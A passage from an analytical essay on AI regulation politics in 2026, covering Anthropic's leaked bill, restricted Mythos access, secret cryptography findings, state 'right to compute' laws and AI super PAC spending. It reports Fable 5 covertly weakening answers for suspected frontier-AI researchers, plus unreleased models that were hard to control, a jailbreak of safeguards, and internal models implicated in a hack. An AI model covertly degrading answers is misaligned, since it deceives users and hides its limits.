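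One of Alexander's arguments was that independent experts are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Some people had also given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also noted that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

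Alexander also showed that company leaders had voiced these fears before they had companies that could benefit. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and work with an international body to avoid an arms race. Anthropic was founded about four years later, so the idea of coordinating can't have begun as a way to protect its lead.

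Alexander's remaining argument was that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Events since the spring of 2026 give this some support. Anthropic warned that Mythos was dangerous, and within months the government had cut off public access to its models. Companies that agreed to slow down faced an antitrust suit. A business that only wanted to hamper startups could have found a way less harmful to itself. Still, a company could attempt a foolish plan, and it may gain from a warning on balance even if the warning harms it badly at first.

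This evidence is very strong against the claim that companies invented the danger, but weaker against the claim that they would benefit from the rules they propose, because the two-part definition of capture doesn't depend on whether the companies are sincere. An executive who believes that his company is the most careful will also believe that the world is safer when it wins. He can then support a rule that hurts his competitors without feeling selfish, and so may be both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

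Amodei (2026) came close to describing this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He explained that his strategy is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He wrote that this works better for the leading company, and admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His safety strategy therefore gives Anthropic the same reason to stay in front as an ordinary business, so outsiders can't infer his motive from Anthropic's efforts to win.

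A rule can also fail when the danger it addresses is real. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on *ai regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that supporters of rules against extinction had not thought much about how capture might make extinction more likely. For example, a law could persuade voters that someone had dealt with the problem when the companies had chosen their own inspectors. People who share Alexander's fears therefore have as much reason to look for capture as people who don't.

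### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was too weak, whereas critics of regulation might have expected harsh rules that only a rich company could satisfy. The comparison below draws on *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and the July FRONTIER Act.

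| | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary suspends it, and the developer may challenge this in court | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | The bill overrides them | The bill overrides them and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

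The draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that without standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set such standards, or define what makes a model safe, unless Congress passed another law.

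If the department asked a court to block a model, the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim was very critical of the draft overall but thought some parts were better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on companies' security and on models that escape their developers' control.

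These terms would most clearly benefit frontier developers in general. Cheap audits and slow suspensions would help OpenAI and a well-funded newcomer as much as Anthropic. The draft therefore gives little support to Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses regulation to crush startups. It fits much better with a common fear among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, that companies would get rules too weak to protect the public.

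Anthropic also had a particular reason to want judges involved, because the government had imposed export controls on its models in June. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, is among those who think the experience left the company too worried about its own treatment. In a remark that Hashim quotes, he wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. But others also benefit when officials must justify themselves to a court. The Center for American Progress wanted limits on the same presidential power for the public's sake. That is a defensible reason to require a court order, but it is harder to see what the public gains from letting auditors certify themselves.

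Congress hasn't passed the draft, so it doesn't meet the definition of capture. At most it was an attempt, and Anthropic has given differing accounts of how serious the attempt was. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said it had only translated existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He also promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei went further in his December post, saying that the text didn't even count as a first draft and that he had never read it.

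His public position by then was stricter than the draft. In the November essay he proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, along with audits and embedded evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the October criticism changed Amodei's mind or whether the draft had never reflected his views. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

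Anthropic's position on state legislation is evidence against the view that it wants only weak rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with the other companies over the proposal, and Amodei says that Anthropic has pushed in Massachusetts and four other states for laws stronger than SB 53. A rule that divides the leading companies can't serve all of them equally. It might still serve Anthropic, if Anthropic already pays for such evaluations and its competitors don't.

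The December post, which Amodei wrote partly to answer Bullock, drew about 1.9 million views and renewed anger. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and said everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power over who could develop AI. Others said his real aim was to suppress open models that threatened its business. Two months earlier, safety advocates had complained that the company's bill would restrict developers too little. The draft supports the advocates' complaint better than Fateev's, since self-certified auditors and a court hearing would hardly keep a new developer out. But Fateev's question about who should write the law applies whatever the draft contained.

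## The charge that companies hoard powerful models

Some of Amodei's critics think he wants to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. The hoarding charge, that safety is a pretext for withholding a model, combines three complaints: that only some people get access, that the company chooses who they are and nobody can appeal, and that the company is lying about its reasons.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a pharmacist who keeps morphine behind the counter gives it to some customers and refuses it to others, but her reason is honest and she follows rules someone else wrote.

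### One model from April to December

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company had no plans to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models this capable, but first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

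In early June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone and gave its vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before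 the release.

The export controls of June 12 cut off access to both versions. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos. In October it set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers the latest version only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Eight months after the first announcement, anyone can pay to use a model of this class, but most people can use it only with the safeguards on.

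### Safety, cost, marketing or market power

Critics offer three other explanations for why Anthropic held Mythos back. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that the model was too expensive to run for everybody, and that Anthropic could release it in June only because it had bought more computing power. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points towards marketing, noting that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later anyone could use it "for the right price". Others suspect that the company wants to keep its best tools away from competitors.

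Each explanation leads one to expect something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | Anthropic keeps the dangerous abilities restricted even when it could afford to sell them widely |
| Computing cost | Anthropic lifts the restrictions as the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Marketing | Outsiders who check the claims find that the danger was exaggerated |
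| Market power | Competitors lose access, whether or not they are dangerous |

The prices give the cost theory some support. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. After the free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Opus 4.8 in June. Fable 5 was 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview, at $10 and $50. If the prices reflect Anthropic's costs, running Mythos Preview for the general public could well have been impractical.

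But cost can't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after June, because Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 and sold at the same price. Mythos 5.2 is even cheaper, at $8 and $40, and customers still have to pass a check to use it. If Anthropic were only short of computers, it would have no reason to sell everyone the model but hold back its skills in hacking and biology.

The marketing theory is harder to test, because a frightening announcement attracts attention whether or not it is true. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it called GPT-2 too risky to release in full, then released it nine months later without disaster. Anthropic gave outsiders ways to check its claims about Mythos. It described a few of the flaws the model had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and said the software's maintainers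 had fixed them. It also published a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of a document, for many of the others. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check whether they match the fingerprint from April.

These checks are good evidence that the ability was real, but they don't show that two months of extra work made it safe to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the two models, concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Amazon warned about a jailbreak three days after the launch. Anthropic may therefore have been right about the danger in April and too confident in June, when it also had a share sale to prepare for.

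Anthropic's choice of partners fits poorly with a plan to keep powerful models from competitors, since Google and Microsoft build their own frontier models and both got Mythos on the first day. OpenAI has also behaved as though the danger were real. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that OpenAI already limited unrestricted access to its own cyber-capable models to vetted researchers and partners. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. If Anthropic had invented the danger, OpenAI, its main rival, could have won customers by selling the same abilities without restrictions. OpenAI had other reasons for caution, though, because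 it had seen what the government did to Anthropic.

Safety is therefore the best explanation for the restrictions that remain on hacking and biology. Cost may have contributed to the delay before June. Anthropic benefited from the publicity, but only its internal records could show whether it chose its words for that purpose, as internal documents did for the tobacco companies.

### What a head start is worth

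Letting defenders use a model first makes sense because software flaws can be fixed. When Apple repairs a flaw that Mythos found, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never use Mythos. If Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, criminals would have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as defenders.

The advantage doesn't last long. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, are six to nine months behind the frontier. That would put the release of an open model with Mythos's abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. The Center also points out that finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and that software makers were already struggling to keep up with the flaws people reported. It would rather spend time and money on faster repairs than on tighter access.

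These criticisms limit the case for a head start but don't defeat it. Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, and a company can restrict a model while paying for repairs, as Anthropic did on a small scale. The stronger objection is about who got the head start. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were launch partners, and customers of a small competitor that was left out could reasonably wonder whether to switch. A hospital running custom software would get no help from Apple's updates and would have to wait until it could check that software with a model of its own.

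### Fable 5's hidden limits

The best evidence for the market-power theory came from Fable 5's 319-page system card, where one paragraph described a restriction on users trying to build frontier AI. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the original wording at length on his blog. If someone asked for help designing the infrastructure for training a large model, for example, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user".

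Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

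The reaction was disproportionate to the 0.03% figure. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the blogger Robert Scoble as writing that he had "never seen the AI community so angry at a major new model release". Lambert called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

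People were angrier about the secrecy than they had been about open refusals, and they had practical reasons. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame her own idea and abandon it. If a classifier wrongly flagged her cancer research as frontier AI development, she wouldn't know to complain, and nobody would correct the mistake. And because the limit was invisible, any user who got a bad answer could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose, even though 99.97% of requests were unaffected.

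Secrecy does have an advantage for the company. A determined user who sees a refusal knows she has hit a limit, so she can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But a company that secretly gave worse answers to users it suspected of misuse would soon have trouble keeping its honest users.

Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman, while warning that as the company refined the classifiers, they might flag more innocent requests. The system card's changelog lists the new policy under June 11. Requests that trigger the classifier in Anthropic's apps now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable instead get a refusal with a reason.

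The company kept the restriction, however, so it addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition. Mowshowitz thinks keeping it is fair, because a company has legitimate reasons not to help others build rival models. In his view, the serious mistake was hiding the restriction. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, so the frontier would continue to advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

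Howard's objection identifies a weakness in the safety argument, because if the danger is that AI is improving too fast, Anthropic's own research adds to it. Anthropic answers in the system card that other developers may be less careful. That could be true, but Anthropic is then judging its own carefulness against its competitors'. Hacking is different, because a criminal with Mythos is dangerous whatever anyone thinks of Anthropic. So the limits on AI research don't show that the restrictions on hacking were a pretext, but they made that charge much easier to believe.

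### Models that nobody outside can use

By late November the argument had moved on to models that the companies hadn't released in any form. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In tests, some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

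Mills's sources, unnamed employees who may not represent their colleagues, were afraid that executives would choose profit over safety and release the models. That fits badly with the idea that safety is a pretext for keeping them. If executives had made up the danger, one would expect people on the inside to say so.

Their account strengthens the complaint about unequal access. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Nobody outside the company could have used the same tool. Outsiders would also be unable to use an unreleased model that was unusually good at designing drugs, trading shares or building its own successor. Under Glasswing, Anthropic at least shared the model with organisations that had interests of their own. A company that keeps a model entirely to itself gets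 all of the advantage, even if it has a good reason for doing so.

Keeping a model inside the company also may not protect the public. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company explained who outside the companies would know if an internal model were too dangerous to use at all.

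### The cryptography findings

In December the companies were withholding findings as well as models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

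Neither the companies nor the government said which kinds of encryption were weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people online guessed instead, with some predicting that much of the internet and the banks would be exposed within days. Secrecy also creates a smaller version of the Glasswing problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their systems to repair first, while a bank has to follow the general advice to replace everything.

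Anthropic's earlier publications suggest that it wasn't simply hoarding the results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, reported weaknesses in a new digital signature scheme and in a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use. On November 30 it published work on the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption, which posed no practical threat either. It kept quiet only about weaknesses in cryptography that people were relying on. That is what one would expect if it was deciding what to publish based on the likely harm, since it could have used any of these discoveries to show off its models.

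*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to go further and asked the companies to pause this research. It is unclear whether they all did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed accounts that it asked for a pause. In *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, the technology columnist Vegter (2026) writes that an attempt by the NSA to control cryptography research is more worrying than the weaknesses.

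Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, separated two questions that the dispute had conflated. She supports care in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and fix them, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stopped looking, their adversaries could find the same weaknesses first. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on trusting her.

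Whether a pause helps depends on how far ahead the American companies are. If their models are the only ones that can find these weaknesses, a pause might keep everyone safe for a while and would leave less for a spy to steal. If others are a few months behind, a pause mostly wastes the advance warning. Secrecy is limited in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, so keeping the weaknesses secret will protect the two companies only if nobody else finds the weaknesses before then, and slower organisations need the secret to last longer.

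### Which complaints oversight would answer

Outside oversight would help most with the problem of unaccountable decisions. Anthropic decides which security teams may use Mythos, and a team it turns down has no independent body to appeal to. A regulator could publish the criteria, hear appeals and require the company to review a restriction after a fixed time. Anthropic suggested something similar in April, writing that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but in October it was still deciding admissions itself.

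Oversight could settle part of the complaint that companies use danger as a pretext for restricting models. Independent testers can establish whether a model is dangerous, but not why a company says it is. They could also check whether a restriction is wider than the danger requires. Such a check would have been useful in June, when the limits on hacking and on AI research appeared in the same document with very different justifications.

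Access would remain unequal even if a regulator decided who got the model. A perfectly fair regulator might approve much the same list of partners, since the companies that maintain the world's operating systems are the obvious ones to go first. It could add hospitals, small security firms and more countries, but any list would exclude some people. Those who think everyone should have the model will object to a regulator's list as much as to a company's.

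The government's role in these decisions is also hard to see. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the results. But a developer whose model the government blocks in secret can't easily defend itself in public, and a citizen who distrusted Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos now has to guess at the NSA's reasons too. Part of the NSA's job is breaking codes, which gives it an interest in keeping some security weaknesses secret.

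Rules that apply only at release could even encourage hoarding. The reviews under the June executive order and the licence in the MONITOR Act both come just before a release. A company that found the process slow or risky could avoid it by keeping its best model inside and using it for its own research. Oversight meant to answer the hoarding charge would therefore have to cover what companies do with the models they keep.

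## How these messages are funded and spread

The anger over Fable's hidden limits seems to have been mostly spontaneous. Developers read one paragraph of a system card, disliked it and complained online without anyone paying them. Other messages about who controls AI spread with help from lobbyists, political donors and paid creators. That help affects how often the public hears a message and whether anyone knows who is behind it, but it doesn't make the message false or the people who repeat it insincere.

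### A Montana law and its copies

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) wrote the complaint about lost liberty into law. It covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or use, for lawful purposes, of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. A restriction that infringes property rights or freedom of expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest, defined as one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve through less restrictive means.

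American courts usually uphold an ordinary business regulation if lawmakers could have had a sensible reason for it, and the challenger has to show that they had none. The Montana test is closer to the one courts use for laws that restrict speech because of its content. Suppose the state required developers to test a model before selling it to hospitals. Normally the state would need only a plausible reason to think testing makes patients safer. Under the Montana test, it would have to show that the danger was grave, that testing was necessary, and that a milder measure, such as a warning label, wouldn't work.

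The Act's list of compelling interests includes stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. An earlier version of the Act's title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead, so legislators seem to have weakened this requirement before passing the bill.

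The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings together state legislators and businesses, writes model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. Its right-to-compute bill is essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Model bills save work for legislators who have few staff. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators with less help and experience were more likely to rely on ALEC's bills. Similar wording in several states therefore doesn't show that voters in each state asked for the same law.

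New Hampshire, where Keith Ammon had proposed a constitutional amendment in 2025, considered an ordinary bill in 2026. Morabito (2026), ALEC's senior director of policy, told a House committee in January that the bill built on many principles of ALEC's model and would move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. He said that more than 2,000 state bills to regulate AI, algorithms and automated decisions had appeared since 2022, and worried that small businesses would face lawsuits and paperwork. He also said that the right would not let criminals do whatever they wanted, because the state could still act against proven harms.

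The emphasis on proven harms is reasonable for a technology whose failures are small and reversible. It suits frontier AI less well, because supporters of oversight want to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a state that had to wait for proof might get it too late to prevent one. How much the Montana law restricts future AI rules could depend on whether a court would accept forecasts and laboratory tests as proof.

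Critics object that the right would mainly protect large operators. A legislature that passes such a statute could later repeal it, or pass a new restriction and declare that it meets the test, but city councils and state agencies could not. House Bill 392 in Ohio explicitly bars local governments and state agencies from restricting the lawful use of computational resources unless they meet a similar test. Few towns want to regulate personal laptops, but many want a say over data centres. Steve Demetriou, one of the Ohio bill's sponsors, has also backed legislation to protect cryptocurrency mines from unfavourable zoning.

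That objection has force, because a company with a data centre has more to gain from such a lawsuit than a hobbyist and can better afford one. But the Montana Act protects people and companies of every size, so a programmer who publishes open weights could also rely on it. Its reach is narrower than its name suggests, because it lets governments act against data-centre nuisances and doesn't override federal law. Montana couldn't use it to block the FRONTIER Act, for example.

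Adam Thierer of R Street says he has argued for a freedom to innovate for 34 years. He says he had no part in writing the original bill, but he hoped other states would copy it "to counter the fear-based narratives". The bill can serve that purpose even where it fails, because each hearing lets supporters describe AI rules as restrictions on a right, and legislators who had never considered the idea have to respond.

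### Two super PAC networks

AI companies or their investors fund both of the main political networks fighting over AI regulation. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to groups connected with the industry. That total includes money from donors on opposing sides of the regulation fight. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics.

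Leading the Future started in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that its network has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, and Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. The table combines Koltai's account with figures from Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending.

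| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main funders | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
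| Spent on races by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

Public First's money is hard to trace because its super PACs must name their donors but its nonprofit need not. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that the money not go to elections. According to Koltai's figures, the same nonprofit passed about $24.3 million to Public First's three super PACs. Outsiders can't tell exactly whose money that was, and a restricted gift may free other money for campaigning.

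Leading the Future has a different transparency problem. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint alleges that this illegally hid which firms were making the advertisements. Voters could still look up the donors.

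### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, and ran for Congress in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Common Dreams reports that Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated" and that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, accused Bores of seeking to "make us lose to China". The first remark questions Bores's motives, and the second presents regulation as dangerous because it would help China, a concern that has little to do with who holds power.

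Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, who lost, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is still about 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores's defeat wasn't clearly a victory for the message against regulation. The side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Voters who preferred Lasher therefore weren't necessarily choosing less oversight. Bores thought the attacks had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). If he was right, the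 spending could have removed a supporter of regulation from the race and still made regulation more prominent.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Most voters who saw these networks' advertisements probably heard no argument about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention it. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also varied their stance on President Trump to suit the audience. In Oregon, an advertisement for the Democrat Val Hoyle mentioned "standing up to big pharma" and local jobs, ArcaMax reported.

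The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise found that most advertisements from AI super PACs in the state's primaries did not explicitly mention AI, and linked this to voters' scepticism about the technology. The networks had a sensible reason to talk about other subjects, since a donor who wants a friendly member of Congress only needs voters to vote for the candidate, whether or not they share the donor's views on AI.

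This kind of spending can influence policy without changing public opinion, even if voters never hear an anti-control message. A politician who sees millions of dollars arrive in a colleague's race may avoid offending the donor or hope for the same help. Legislators who back down for these reasons may then say they are defending innovation or freedom, which makes the donor's influence look like a change of mind.

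In the Kansas Senate race, an advertisement from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future used the control frame directly. It promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican, who lost. That is far too little to have decided a Senate race, so his defeat is almost no evidence of whether the warning worked.

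Voters probably saw many more advertisements that cast technology companies as the powerful villains. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding these companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, which may have cost $60 million. Tech Oversight had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Many of the newer advertisements linked a Republican to billionaires, data centres or the cost of living, rather than to dangerous models.

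Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to make the change look decisive. It argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. That is good evidence that many Democratic strategists expected the message to help, but they could have been wrong, and a message that wins votes may not change opinions about AI rules.

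### What the November results can't show

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to the tracker cited in Sataua's article. Their biggest investment in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a group that supports data centres spent about $4.8 million (nearly $4.1 million, according to White) on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won by about four points.

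Public First described the November results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan reported. Some individual races fit that description, but others don't:

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and a data-centre group supported the Republican | Democrat won |
| Florida's 25th District | Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, and Public First's network about $857,000 on the Republican | Democrat won |
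| Montana's 1st District | American Mission spent about $590,000 on the Republican | Republican conceded |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat won |

Democrats did well everywhere in the general election and won control of Congress, which is a simpler explanation for those results than money for stricter rules. Florida and the Bores primary alone might suggest that such money backfires, while South Carolina and Colorado alone might suggest the opposite.

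Spending unrelated to AI followed the same pattern. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) found that only 44% of the $3.2 billion in outside general-election spending backed winners in races called by mid-November. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, spent all of its $281.5 million on the winning side, while SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, spent only 3% of its $345.1 million on the winning side. AI groups that supported Republicans would probably have done badly whatever their message.

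A high success rate would have been just as hard to interpret, because donors can choose candidates who are already likely to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined this problem using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million in general-election spending into safe seats.

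The ballot measures on data centres tested opinion more directly. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. But a data centre brings noise, construction and demand for electricity to a particular place. Someone who votes against one may have no opinion about audits of frontier models, or may not trust the federal government to run them.

To find out whether an anti-control advertisement persuades people, researchers would need to show it to randomly chosen voters or places, withhold it from similar ones, and ask both groups about oversight several weeks later. Campaigns instead concentrate advertising where they expect it to help. In the New York primary, the same voters also heard attacks, replies and news coverage of the spending itself, so nobody can separate the effect of one message from the rest.

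### Paid influencers

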